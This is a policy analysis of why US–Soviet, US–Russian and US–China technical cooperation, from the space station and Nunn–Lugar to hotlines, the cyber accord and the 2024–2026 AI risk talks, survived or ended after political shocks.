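A sceptic could say that these arrangements lasted because they required so little of either country. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the Incidents at Sea Agreement does not affect the size, weapons or structure of either side's forces. The lock disclosure, the smallpox campaign and the Non-Proliferation Treaty also did not cap the superpowers' arsenals, and both countries built thousands more warheads during this period.

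The objection is right that such arrangements require little of rival powers, but they can still have large effects. Within about ten years, the smallpox campaign ended a disease that had been killing more people than most wars. National vaccination programmes were already improving, so some of the lives it saved would have been saved without the superpowers, though probably more slowly.

Pedrozo, citing the retired American admiral Eric McVadon, says that incidents at sea fell from 100 to 40 a year within two years of the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. This rough figure is second-hand and doesn't account for how often the ships met, so some of the fall could reflect fewer encounters. Better relations in the early 1970s may also have made crews more careful. The count also depends on captains reporting incidents, and the U.S. Navy complained in 2022 that its crews were under-reporting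 those with Russia.

The improvement outlasted détente, so détente cannot explain all of it. In 1985, after several of the tensest years of the Cold War, Navy Secretary John Lehman said that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. In 1983, he had said that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the annual review and it stopped. He had also said that the Americans changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers after the Soviets complained. The agreement therefore probably reduced dangerous encounters, although nobody can say whether any of those it prevented would have led to war.

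The benefits of the other two arrangements are harder to measure. There is no public count of unauthorised launches that locks prevented. The Kalahari intervention stopped a South African test, but it is unclear whether that test would have encouraged other countries to build bombs.

Low stakes also don't fully explain which arrangements lasted. The scientific seminars and the space agreement required no military concessions, yet the Americans cut them within three years of the invasion of Afghanistan. Cutting them was attractive because many Americans believed that the Soviets gained more from the exchanges, and because it seemed to punish Moscow while doing little harm to the United States. Missing a naval review, by contrast, would have left the US Navy with nowhere to complain about the *Harlan County*.

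## US–Russian technical cooperation after 2014

By 2014 the United States and Russia were doing more technical work together than the superpowers had during the Cold War. They jointly ran a space station, and American money and experts helped guard Russian bomb material. The space station partnership continued through Russia's annexation of Crimea in March 2014 and its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Most of the nuclear security work ended within a year of the annexation, and some had stopped before it.

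### Why neither country could run the station alone

The International Space Station orbits about 400 kilometres up, where a little air slows it, so engines must regularly raise its orbit. NASA's *The International Space Station*, last updated in July 2024, explains how the partners divided the work. Russian engines and cargo ships raised the orbit and moved the station out of the way of debris. American gyroscopes, which are heavy spinning wheels, kept it pointed in the right direction from day to day, but Russian thrusters had to take over when the wheels reached the limit of the turning force they could absorb. In return, American solar panels supplied part of the Russian segment's electricity, and NASA satellites carried most of the communication with the ground.

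The International Space Station needed Russian engines to stay in orbit reliably, and the Russian segment needed American electricity because it produced too little of its own. Neither country could easily detach its half, because the segments share software and many connections, and the station was never designed to be taken apart. Each country also trains its crew mainly for its own segment, so at least one American and one Russian have to be on board.

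On 2 April 2014, two weeks after Russia's annexation of Crimea, NASA suspended contact with Russian officials. The ban covered visits, meetings and email, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *NASA suspends relations with Russia, but Putin holds all the cards*. CBS News' *Space station exempt from ban on NASA-Russia contact* (2014) reported that the suspension apparently followed a State Department directive to several agencies. The only exception was for "operational International Space Station activities", as quoted in The Space Review.

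Washington had little choice but to insulate the space station from the dispute. NASA had retired its shuttle in 2011, and until 2020 its astronauts could reach the station only by paid seats on Russian Soyuz spacecraft. In May 2014 Dmitry Rogozin, the Russian deputy prime minister in charge of space, said that Russia would not keep the station going after 2020. But in February 2015 Russia's space agency backed a plan to continue until 2024.

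By 2022 the United States could fly its own crews on SpaceX's Crew Dragon, but it still needed Russian engines. Rogozin, by then head of the space agency Roscosmos, suggested that sanctions might cause the station to fall out of orbit. Universe Today recounts that a Russian state news agency showed an animation of the Russian modules detaching. In July Moscow replaced Rogozin, and NASA and Roscosmos signed an agreement to exchange seats. Three Russians would fly on Crew Dragon and three Americans on Soyuz by 2024, according to Kommersant's *«Роскосмос» и NASA в четвертый раз продлят перекрестные полеты на МКС*.

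The exchange protects the station against losing all its trained operators from one country. If every American flew on Crew Dragon and a fault grounded it, or a medical emergency sent its crew home early, nobody on board could fully run the American segment. With an American on each Soyuz and a Russian on each Crew Dragon, one spacecraft can leave and both segments still have someone trained to run them. Neither side pays the other for the seats.

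### The station in 2026

The United States now depends less on Russian engines to keep the International Space Station in orbit. An American Cygnus cargo ship raised the station's orbit in 2022, though it needed Russian thrusters to hold the station steady. On 29 December 2025, a SpaceX cargo Dragon raised the orbit by firing its engines for more than 19 minutes, according to NASA (2025). Spaceflight Now's *NASA, SpaceX to launch Cargo Dragon* describes these boosts as part of NASA's preparations for the end of the station.

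Yet the two countries have extended their cooperation. In July 2026 Roscosmos chief Dmitry Bakanov agreed to support the station through 2030, two years longer than Russia had promised, according to *Russia Agrees to ISS Operations, Seat-Swaps, Through 2030*. Profile's *Соглашение с Роскосмосом о перекрестных полетах на МКС продлено до 2030 года* (2026) reports that NASA confirmed in November that the seat exchange would also continue until 2030. Bakanov says the Americans asked for this.

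The end date for the International Space Station is still uncertain. In July a Russian deputy prime minister's office described a joint plan to wind down flights in late 2030, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026). By October he was discussing an extension to 2032 with the other partners (*Roscosmos Başkanı Bakanov, çapraz uçuşların 2030'a uzatıldığını açıkladı*). NASA still aims for 2030 but says no technical problem prevents the station from operating longer.

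The most serious recent dispute concerned a leaking tunnel in the Russian segment. In June 2026 Roscosmos planned to have cosmonauts saw through part of the tunnel's interior to reach a suspected leak. NASA feared this would endanger the structure, and five of the seven crew members sheltered in the docked Crew Dragon. Roscosmos dropped the plan and applied more sealant. In October it was reportedly preparing to close the tunnel permanently. One Russian analyst said NASA had pressed for this, according to Antena 3's *Rusia nu a reușit nici după 7 ani să repare scurgerea*, though neither agency had announced it. The agencies agreed on the 2030 date a month after the June dispute.

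### What the nuclear security work achieved

The Soviet collapse left Russia with tens of thousands of nuclear weapons and too little money to look after them. The Nunn–Lugar programme, named after the two US senators who sponsored it, paid to dismantle weapons and guard those that remained. It had cost about $5 billion by 2012, according to The Moscow Times. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency published its last totals in May 2013, in DTRA's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013):

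| | Stock around 1994 | Eliminated by May 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads (deactivated) | 13,300 | 7,616 |
| Land-based long-range missiles | 1,473 | 926 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 936 | 695 |
| Missile submarines | 48 | 33 |
| Bombers | 233 | 155 |

The programme also improved security at 24 nuclear weapons storage sites. The totals include Ukraine, Kazakhstan and other former Soviet states as well as Russia. Arms treaties required many of these cuts anyway, so American money mainly made them faster and safer.

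According to CISAC's *Nuclear cooperation essential*, the two countries' weapons laboratories began cooperating in February 1992, when their directors visited each other's sites, including Los Alamos and the formerly secret city of Sarov. The scientists started with joint research and later worked on protecting bomb material. Each country helped the other. Belfer Center's *Rebuilding U.S.-Russian Nuclear Security Cooperation* reports that in the 1990s Russian experts found a fault in American software for tracking nuclear material that could make material disappear from the records.

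Hecker (2023) points out in *Epilogue* that nobody stole or sold a Russian nuclear weapon and that very little nuclear material went missing. Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos and helped start the exchanges, so he has a stake in their reputation. Russia's own guards and officials also deserve credit. But the improvements at individual sites were real, and Russia could hardly have paid for them in the 1990s.

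### Russia stops accepting help

Russia began to end its work with the United States under the Nunn–Lugar agreement before the Crimea crisis. The agreement dated from 1992, when Moscow had little bargaining power, and it shielded the United States and its contractors from most liability for accidents. In October 2012 the Russian Foreign Ministry called for "a more modern legal framework", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nunn-Lugar Program’s Future Uncertain*. The Atlantic Council reported that officials said Russia's finances had improved and that it might continue some of the work with its own money.

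The old agreement lapsed in June 2013. A narrower one let the US Energy Department keep working with Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear corporation, but ended the work with Russia's defence ministry. The two countries had already finished major security upgrades at warhead storage sites, but they never carried out some of the planned training and maintenance.

After Russia annexed Crimea, the remaining work shrank quickly. Talks in Moscow in December 2014 ended with a signed declaration that stopped most of the cooperation on 1 January 2015, according to Bellona. *Most U.S.-Russian Nuclear Work Ends* (Arms Control Association, 2015) reports that the decision left upgrades at eight Rosatom sites unfinished, though Russia said it would pay for the work itself. American funding was also in doubt, because in December 2014 Congress voted to withhold the $92.3 million that the Energy Department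 had requested for nuclear material security in Russia.

Both governments had already stopped their weapons scientists from meeting. Washington still wanted to work on security but withheld approval for joint science and nuclear energy projects. Moscow wanted the joint science but had lost interest in American help with security. Hecker argues that neither government got what it wanted because each treated the cooperation the other wanted as a favour, when both needed all of it.

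Russia's decision was only partly about money. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security expert at Harvard, told PRI (2015) that it was no longer politically acceptable for Russian leaders to present their country as "a weak country that needs US help". Rosatom said it would resume cooperation "strictly on the basis of equality, mutual benefit, and respect". American auditors had been able to check how Russian sites used American equipment, but Russia had no comparable role in the United States. This arrangement had seemed generous in 1992, but twenty years later Russia was richer and found it humiliating.

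Russian officials also described the 1990s as a time when Washington exploited their country's weakness. Hecker (2016) rejects this description of the nuclear cooperation, noting that Russia's nuclear complex never collapsed and lost no secrets. He makes a good case that Russia benefited, but Russian officials could still have resented the help. The dispute over terms in 2012 suggests that the annexation of Crimea hastened the end of an arrangement Russia already disliked.

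Much of the cooperation that survived did not involve Russia receiving American help. The two countries continued to remove Russian-supplied bomb-grade uranium from other countries and exchanged advice on transport security. But American experts also kept helping to protect a few Russian sites outside Rosatom's control, so resentment at receiving help does not explain every decision.

### The plutonium agreement

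Resentment of American aid is an even weaker explanation for the end of the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement, because the agreement gave both countries equal duties. Signed in 2000 and amended in 2010, it required each country to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium. US officials estimated that the material could make about 17,000 weapons, according to The Moscow Times (2025).

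Both countries were to turn the plutonium into reactor fuel. The cost of the American fuel plant rose sharply, and in 2016 the Obama administration proposed diluting the plutonium and burying it instead. Burning plutonium in a reactor changes its composition and makes it less suitable for weapons, but diluting it does not. Russia objected that the United States could recover the material later. The complaint was reasonable, because the agreement required both governments to approve any other method.

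But when Vladimir Putin suspended the agreement in October 2016, his decree went far beyond this complaint, citing "unfriendly actions" by the United States (Reif 2016, *Russia Suspends Plutonium Agreement*). Before Russia would resume the agreement, Washington had to reduce NATO forces in countries that had joined since 2000, repeal sanctions on Russian officials and compensate Russia for the sanctions imposed since 2014. Tying the agreement to these demands had almost no chance of working, because Washington would not concede so much to dispose of plutonium that neither country needed for weapons.

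In October 2025 Russia denounced the agreement. The 2016 decree had also banned any military use of Russia's 34 tonnes of plutonium, and that ban appears to remain in force unless Putin revokes it, according to IPFM's *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025). As with the New START limits after 2023, Russia kept a formal pledge but gave up the arrangements for verifying it.

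### Chemical weapons and close calls in Syria

The removal of Syria's chemical weapons continued through the Crimea crisis. The United States and Russia had agreed to it in September 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus. The UN and the international body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons supervised the work. Russia pressed its ally Bashar al-Assad to cooperate, and an American ship neutralised about 600 tonnes of the most dangerous chemicals at sea. The last declared chemicals left Syria in June 2014, three months after Russia annexed Crimea.

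Russia and the United States both wanted to remove Syria's chemical weapons quickly. Russia had spared Assad from American air strikes, and the United States could get rid of the weapons without fighting. But Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons was incomplete. Syrian forces used sarin again in April 2017, and that November Russia vetoed an extension of the inquiry that had blamed them for the attack.

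After Russia began bombing in Syria in 2015, the two militaries agreed on flight safety rules and opened a telephone line between an American command centre in Qatar and Russia's air base in Syria. Moscow said twice in 2017 that it was suspending the arrangement, but officers kept talking. In February 2018 the Americans used the line to ask about a force threatening their position. The Russian officers denied that the force was theirs, and the Americans bombed it, killing Russian mercenaries. The line helped keep aircraft apart but could not prevent a clash with fighters whom Moscow would not acknowledge. It was still in use after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

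### Science and the Arctic after 2022

The Arctic Council, a forum of eight states that includes Russia and the United States, kept working after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. In March 2022 the other seven members paused their participation. They resumed projects without Russia that June, and in 2024 all eight agreed to restart some expert work through online meetings.

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, let its cooperation agreement with Russia expire in November 2024. This affected about 500 scientists at Russian institutions, but CERN kept its links with an international institute near Moscow. CERN's mostly European member states, not the United States, made the decision.

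After its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia remained a partner in ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in France. The seven partners, including the United States and China, mostly contribute parts instead of cash, and a large Russian magnet arrived in early 2023. Replacing Russia's parts would have delayed a project that was already years late, and the ITER treaty has no procedure for expelling a member.

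### Which explanation fits best

The table compares these cases on four features that might have kept cooperation going. Some of the entries are matters of judgement.

| Arrangement | Outcome | Sides needed each other | Equal terms | Stopping had an early, visible cost | More than two parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space station | Continued | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear security work in Russia | Mostly ended, 2013–2014 | Partly | No | No | No |
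| Plutonium agreement | Suspended 2016, denounced 2025 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Syrian chemical weapons | Declared stocks removed, 2014 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Syria military line | Continued after 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Arctic Council | Paused 2022, partly resumed | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| CERN | Mostly ended, 2024 | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| ITER | Continued | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

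Multilateral membership is the weakest explanation for which cooperation survived. CERN and the Arctic Council had many members and still broke with Russia, while the Syria line survived with only two parties. Having more members can make a break easier, because the rest can carry on without the excluded country, as the other seven Arctic states did.

A lack of equal status helps explain why Russia abandoned Nunn–Lugar, but equal status is not enough to sustain cooperation. Russia suspended the plutonium agreement even though it gave both countries the same duties.

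Mutual dependence better explains which cooperation survived. The main counterexample is the Arctic Council, where the other countries paused work with Russia even though it has about half the Arctic coastline and their climate researchers need Russian data. But they could tolerate missing data for a few years, whereas the space station's crew could not wait for engines or electricity.

The explanation that fits these outcomes best is therefore how much a government would lose by ending cooperation, provided that the loss would come soon and the government could see it. Mutual dependence often creates such a loss, so eight cases are too few to separate this explanation fully from mutual dependence itself. Nuclear security is the hardest case to explain by potential losses, because stolen bomb material could have caused a disaster, above all in Russia. But a theft was only a possibility, and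 Moscow believed that it could pay for its own guards.

In hindsight, one can also easily assume that any cooperation that survived was too damaging to stop. This objection is weaker for the International Space Station, because NASA exempted it in the same memo that suspended the agency's other contacts with Russia.

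## US–China hotlines and dialogues before AI

Since 1998, China and the United States have set up a presidential hotline, a defence telephone link, regular talks on safety at sea and several other dialogues. In serious crises, China has often not answered, or one side has cut off contact for months. Neither country depended on these channels the way the space station's crew depended on Russian engines, so stopping them did little immediate harm.

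### Seven shocks

The table covers the best-known breaks. The last column gives the time until the next regular talks between senior defence officials, unless otherwise noted. *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (Kan 2014), a report for Congress, gives most of the dates up to 2010.

| Date | Shock | Cut or unused | Kept | Time to restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1999 | NATO bombs China's embassy in Belgrade by mistake | China suspends military contacts; Jiang Zemin does not take President Clinton's call for days | A visit on air traffic control | 9 months |
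| April 2001 | US and Chinese military aircraft collide | US limits military contacts | Special maritime meeting in September | 20 months |
| October 2008 | US arms sales to Taiwan | China suspends some military exchanges | Coordination against pirates off Somalia | 5 months |
| January 2010 | US arms sales to Taiwan | China suspends military exchanges | Annual strategic and economic dialogue | 10 months |
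| August 2022 | House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visits Taiwan | China cancels defence talks and suspends climate talks | Contact between leaders and diplomats | 17 months |
| February 2023 | US shoots down a Chinese balloon | China refuses a defence call; US postpones its secretary of state's visit | Contact between diplomats | Defence talks already cut; visit took place 4 months later |
| July 2024 | US arms sales to Taiwan | China halts nuclear talks | Maritime talks | Nuclear talks still halted in November 2026, after 28 months |

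In six of the seven cases, one government suspended or limited contact. China did so five times and the United States once, in 2001, when Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld began approving military contacts case by case. The balloon incident is the exception because China had already cut most defence talks six months earlier.

The five completed gaps lasted 5, 9, 10, 17 and 20 months, so the median is 10. Including the unfinished gap in the nuclear talks raises the median to 13.5 months.

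This list makes the contacts look more fragile than they are, because it leaves out several shocks in Kan's chronology that did not interrupt them. In October 2006 a Chinese submarine came within five miles of an American aircraft carrier, yet the two navies went ahead with a search and rescue exercise the next month. In January 2007 China destroyed a satellite in a weapons test, and 17 days later a senior Chinese general began a visit to the United States. In March 2009 Chinese ships harassed American surveillance vessels, and a month later the head of the US Navy went to China. Adding these three cases lowers the rate of suspension from six in seven to six in ten, and a full list would probably lower it further.

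In all three added cases, the United States kept talking even though China had alarmed it, whereas China usually stopped talking when the United States angered it. A 1999 Center for Naval Analyses study, cited by Kan, helps explain the difference. American officers wanted to start with practical contacts and build towards political trust, while the Chinese military wanted political agreement first. If practical contact is a reward for good relations, it makes sense to withdraw it when relations worsen. Stopping talks also let China protest without giving up much, although it did not stop the arms sales.

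### Climate and nuclear talks

Three days after Pelosi arrived in Taiwan, China cancelled its maritime talks, defence policy talks and planned calls between regional commanders with the United States. It also suspended cooperation on climate, drugs, crime, legal assistance and the return of illegal migrants. A year earlier, Foreign Minister Wang Yi had warned the American climate envoy that a climate "oasis" could not survive if a "desert" surrounded it. China was openly making climate cooperation depend on the wider relationship, even though climate had nothing to do with Taiwan.

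The climate talks resumed first. Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden agreed to restart them in November 2022, three months after the break, while the defence talks took more than a year to resume. Climate work improved China's standing abroad and did not require it to discuss its military forces, so Beijing probably had more to gain from restarting it. The climate talks faded again in 2025, after the United States announced it would leave the Paris climate agreement for a second time.

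The nuclear talks were weak before China halted them. Presidents Bush and Hu Jintao agreed in 2006 to discuss nuclear weapons, but experts did not meet until April 2008, and the commander of China's missile force kept declining American invitations. The next official meeting was in November 2023. No others followed before China halted the talks in July 2024, two months after the first official talks on AI.

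Beijing may have used the arms sales to Taiwan as an excuse to stop talks it did not much want. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) cites the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang, who argues that Beijing puts secrecy and its ability to retaliate ahead of reducing risks. The maritime talks, which had resumed three months earlier, continued, so China was more selective in 2024 than in 2022, when it cut many talks at once.

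### Why nobody answers the phone

Admiral Joseph Prueher commanded American forces in the Pacific during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1996. When a Chinese naval officer later asked him what he had been thinking during the crisis, he replied, "I remember wishing I had your telephone number." The presidential hotline opened in May 1998, and Prueher became ambassador to China the following year. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane, which made an emergency landing on China's Hainan island. Freeman and McFarland write that the Chinese foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer Prueher's call. China detained the 24 crew members for 11 days.

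The Pentagon formally proposed a separate military line in 2004. China agreed in principle in 2007, and the two sides signed an agreement on the Defense Telephone Link in February 2008. They first used it operationally that May, to discuss American relief flights after an earthquake in Sichuan. Defence Secretary Robert Gates did not use it when Chinese ships harassed American vessels in March 2009. According to Admiral Mike Mullen, then the top US military officer, the Chinese military did not agree to actually use the link until May 2011. The two militaries later used it for routine calls and added video in 2015.

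The link connects the two defence establishments. When one side asks for a call, the other decides whether to accept, when to talk and who will speak, so conversations need notice. This suits the Chinese system, in which officials wait for the top leadership to settle on a response. A Chinese officer who talked to the Americans before then could be accused of being under foreign influence. Freeman and McFarland think a decision may take days or longer, by which time a fast-moving crisis could be over.

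After an American fighter shot down the Chinese balloon on 4 February 2023, Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his counterpart, Wei Fenghe. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*, China's defence ministry said Wei had declined because the United States had "failed to create a proper atmosphere". Fortune (2023) adds that Chinese leaders suspect Washington of using hotlines to avoid the consequences of its provocations.

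The link worked better in October 2020. Chinese officials feared that President Donald Trump might start a military crisis before the election. Experts in unofficial talks passed these fears to the Pentagon, and General Mark Milley, the top US military officer, later called his Chinese counterpart to reassure him. An expert named Zhao told the Institute for Security and Technology (2024) that China typically favours private, direct communication when it is genuinely worried about escalation.

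That explains the difference between 2020 and 2023 fairly well. In 2020 Beijing feared an attack and wanted to know what the Americans intended. In 2023 the balloon was already down, and a call would mainly have let Austin explain why. The refusal shows that China will not necessarily answer just because the US wants to explain an incident, but not that it would ignore a call if it feared war. China may also be slower than the US to recognise a dangerous incident as a crisis.

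### Seat belts for speeders

Beijing also has an argument against safety channels in general. American ships and aircraft regularly operate near China's coast, and China wants them to leave. Rules that make close encounters safer could encourage the United States to keep coming, and agreeing to such rules could look like accepting that the Americans have a right to be there.

Uncertainty may have military value for China too. Kurt Campbell, a former US assistant secretary of state whom Kan quotes, wrote in 2014 that China deters others by creating doubt about what it will do. If he is right, contact that makes Chinese forces easier to understand would weaken deterrence.

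The United States replies that international law allows military ships and aircraft to operate outside a country's territorial sea, which extends 12 nautical miles from the coast. It would therefore continue these operations with or without safety rules, and the lack of rules would only endanger crews. American officials can also point to China's own conduct. In 2014 China's navy joined a US-led exercise off Hawaii for the first time, and also sent a spy ship to watch from inside America's exclusive economic zone, which extends 200 nautical miles from the coast.

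China's cuts to safety channels after Pelosi's visit were a rough test of the seat-belt argument. If weaker channels restrained the United States, its patrols should have become rarer, but they continued. The Pentagon said in October 2023 that Chinese aircraft had made more than 180 risky interceptions in two years, more than in the previous decade. The Pentagon decides what counts as risky, so the number is open to dispute, but it shows that American aircraft kept flying. The evidence favours the American side on this narrow point, but it does not resolve China's objection that safety rules treat the patrols as normal. That objection concerns what each country may do, and it would remain even if the two countries understood each other perfectly.

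### The maritime talks

The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, signed in January 1998, has been the most durable of these channels. Its original text committed the two militaries only to meet and discuss safety at sea and in the air. Unlike the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, it had no rules for close encounters. It also had no procedure for communicating in a crisis. Randy Schriver, a former American official, said Washington had avoided the older agreement's name because of its "Cold War connotations". He thought China cared more about stopping American reconnaissance than about the agreement.

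Progress was slow. The two navies took eight years to arrange their first joint search and rescue exercise, and the maritime talks did not take place in 2007. In October 2010 the Chinese delegation refused to accept that an accident was possible, because it would blame any collision on the American presence. But in April 2014 China's navy accepted a multinational code for unplanned encounters at sea, which it had blocked in 2012. Also in 2014, the two countries concluded memoranda on air and maritime encounters and on giving notice of major military activities. The two sides could then use the maritime talks to review how these rules were being applied.

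China suspended its maritime security talks with the US in August 2022 and resumed them in April 2024, and the two sides have met twice a year since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. The Straits Times' *US, China held maritime security talks in Hawaii, Chinese navy says* reports that the April 2025 session was the first working-level military meeting of Trump's second term. The two countries were starting a tariff war at the time. A second session followed in Hawaii that November.

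In December 2025 Washington announced about $11 billion in arms sales to Taiwan, more than the packages that led to suspensions in 2008 and 2010. The maritime working group still met in Hawaii in May 2026. Anadolu's *Chinese, US militaries hold talks to ‘avoid miscalculation’* (2026) reports that China condemned American "close-in reconnaissance" at the meeting but also said that communication helped frontline troops avoid miscalculation. The two sides met again in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, while their presidents were meeting in Shenzhen. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that they reviewed how each side had followed the encounter rules that year and agreed on topics for 2027.

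*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, cites the maritime talks as evidence that a regular, narrow dialogue can last. The record since 2024 supports this, although the two presidents were also trying to improve relations for much of that time. The narrow scope did not keep the talks going in 2022, but it probably made them easier to restart, since mid-ranking officers could meet again without either government changing its policy on Taiwan.

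Other military contacts also recovered. The Chinese general responsible for the area around Taiwan met the head of US forces in the Pacific for the first time at a conference in Canada that ended on 2 September 2026, according to Global Times' *Taiwan region must understand signals from the China-US theater commanders’ meeting* (2026). Later that month the two governments agreed to complete a memorandum on crisis communication, and officials discussed practical mechanisms in Washington on 2 and 3 November (UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*). Freeman and McFarland describe a similar pattern in earlier years, when the presidential hotline followed the 1996 Taiwan Strait crisis and a working group on crisis communication followed the quarrels of 2020. In their account, China uses such negotiations to repair relations, so its willingness to sign is weak evidence that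 it will answer in the next crisis.

### What the United States cut

Apart from Rumsfeld's restrictions in 2001, the main American cuts to contact came through laws and budgets and have lasted longer than most Chinese suspensions. Since 2011, a law sponsored by Representative Frank Wolf has barred NASA from spending money on bilateral work with China without specific permission. Wolf cited spying and China's human rights record. Congress has kept renewing the ban, though later versions let NASA proceed if it certifies that a contact would not transfer sensitive technology. In 2021, the two countries could still exchange orbital data to keep their Mars spacecraft from colliding.

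The law reduced the risk of losing technology, but it also kept the two space programmes from depending on each other. China began assembling its own space station in 2021. Washington and Beijing lack the mutual dependence that gave Washington and Moscow a strong reason to keep cooperating in orbit after 2022.

President Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed the wider science agreement in 1979. It provided a framework for government research, including a large study in China showing that folic acid prevents some serious birth defects. The governments usually renewed it for five years at a time. But in 2023 and early 2024, Washington agreed only to six-month extensions, because many in Congress thought China gained more from the agreement and used it to strengthen its military. It lapsed in August 2024.

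In December 2024 the two governments signed a five-year replacement, backdated to August. It covers only basic research and excludes critical and emerging technologies, including AI. It also adds protections for researchers and requires more equal access to data. The agreement survived because the two sides removed the subjects that worried Washington most, but scientists might have had the most to discuss about shared dangers in those same subjects.

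### Nuclear security and Track II

Cooperation on nuclear security partly recovered after the spying allegations of the late 1990s. In 2011 the US and China agreed to build a training centre near Beijing for people who guard nuclear material, and it opened in 2016. They also worked together to convert Chinese-built research reactors in Ghana and Nigeria to run without weapons-grade uranium. This cooperation helped protect both countries from nuclear terrorism without revealing much about either side's weapons.

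American support was limited from the start. A law passed in January 2013 capped defence funding for the Beijing centre at $7 million. Official cooperation shrank as relations worsened later in the decade, and in 2019 the US government stopped funding a long-running unofficial dialogue on nuclear weapons. That dialogue resumed in Shanghai in March 2024, four months before China halted the official talks. Committees of scientists from the two countries have also discussed arms control since the 1980s, and in 2008 they published an English–Chinese glossary of nuclear terms.

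Track II meetings survived partly because attending them commits neither government to anything, but politics can still disrupt them. Retired American and Chinese officers began meeting in 2008 as the Sanya Initiative, and they had to postpone a session when China suspended military exchanges over arms sales in 2010. Some American critics also doubted that the Chinese participants were really unofficial. At the first meeting, the Chinese side asked the retired Americans for help with its objections to US laws, including the one that governs relations with Taiwan. Track II meetings can carry a warning, as they did in 2020, but governments have to judge whether the participants are speaking for themselves or for their government.

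### The 2015 cyber accord

China and the United States set up an official working group on cyber issues in 2013. China left it in May 2014, after American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking companies. In September 2015, while the United States was threatening sanctions, Xi and President Barack Obama reached an agreement. Each promised that his government would not conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage. The two governments also agreed to help each other investigate cybercrime and to hold regular ministerial talks, and they set up a cybercrime hotline in 2016.

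The promise did not cover ordinary spying. Hackers had recently stolen the personnel records of more than 21 million people from the US government, and a similar theft after the accord would not have broken it.

The security company FireEye reported that successful break-ins by the Chinese groups it tracked fell from 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016, but the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the accord. Xi was then reorganising the military and cracking down on corruption, which may have stopped officers from hacking for private profit. The criminal charges and the threat of sanctions may also have contributed.

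In November 2018, a senior official at the US National Security Agency said China was well outside the limits of the agreement. The next month, US prosecutors charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign against technology service companies and their clients, and said the men had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. China denied stealing commercial secrets.

Assessments differ partly because they cover different years. A study that stops in 2016 finds a sharp fall in hacking, while one that continues to 2018 finds that it returned. FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected, and some hacking moved from the military to the more careful Ministry of State Security, so better concealment may explain part of the apparent fall. Motive is even harder to observe. The accord allowed the theft of an aircraft engine design to help the air force but not to help a state-owned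 manufacturer, and the same stolen file could serve both.

The accord most likely helped to extend a decline that American pressure and Chinese reforms had started. It had no inspectors and no agreed method for determining who was behind an attack. Neither government formally withdrew from the promise, but they let the ministerial talks lapse after a meeting in October 2017.

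## The US–China talks on AI risk, 2023 to 2026

The United States and China are known to have held two official sessions on AI risk, in Geneva in May 2024 and in the United States in September 2026. Their presidents have also made promises about AI at summits, including one made only in conversation. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. By mid-November neither government had said publicly what would count as an incident, and in early December it was still unclear whether the round of talks due in November had taken place.

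| Date | Meeting | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, near San Francisco | Agreement to hold government talks on AI |
| 14 May 2024 | Officials, in Geneva | Separate statements, no joint text |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi, in Lima | Statement on human control of nuclear use |
| 13–15 May 2026 | Donald Trump and Xi, in Beijing | Agreement to start a new dialogue |
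| 19–20 September 2026 | Scott Bessent and He Lifeng, in the United States | First session of the new dialogue |
| 23–25 September 2026 | Trump and Xi, in Washington | Agreement on an incident channel and a November round |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi, in Shenzhen | Unwritten understanding on military AI |
| 27 November 2026 | Reported date of the next round | Unconfirmed on 4 December |

### Geneva and Lima

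At a meeting in November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to start talks on AI and to restore military contacts. Their officials met in Geneva for the AI talks in May 2024.

The United States and China sent different kinds of officials to the talks. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, with senior officials who worked on AI safety and sensitive technologies. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation, and the science ministry, the internet regulator and other technical agencies had only a supporting role. Geopolitechs infers that China saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had once seen climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialised channel on risk. China's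 lead officials specialised in relations with the United States, so a detailed discussion of how to test AI models would have been difficult.

Washington called the talks "candid and constructive", and Beijing called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". According to the American statement, the US side raised the misuse of AI, including by China. According to the Chinese statement, China objected to American restrictions on its AI industry, including export controls on chips. The two sides issued no joint statement and announced no project. China also wanted the United Nations to have the central role in making global rules for AI, which the United States did not endorse.

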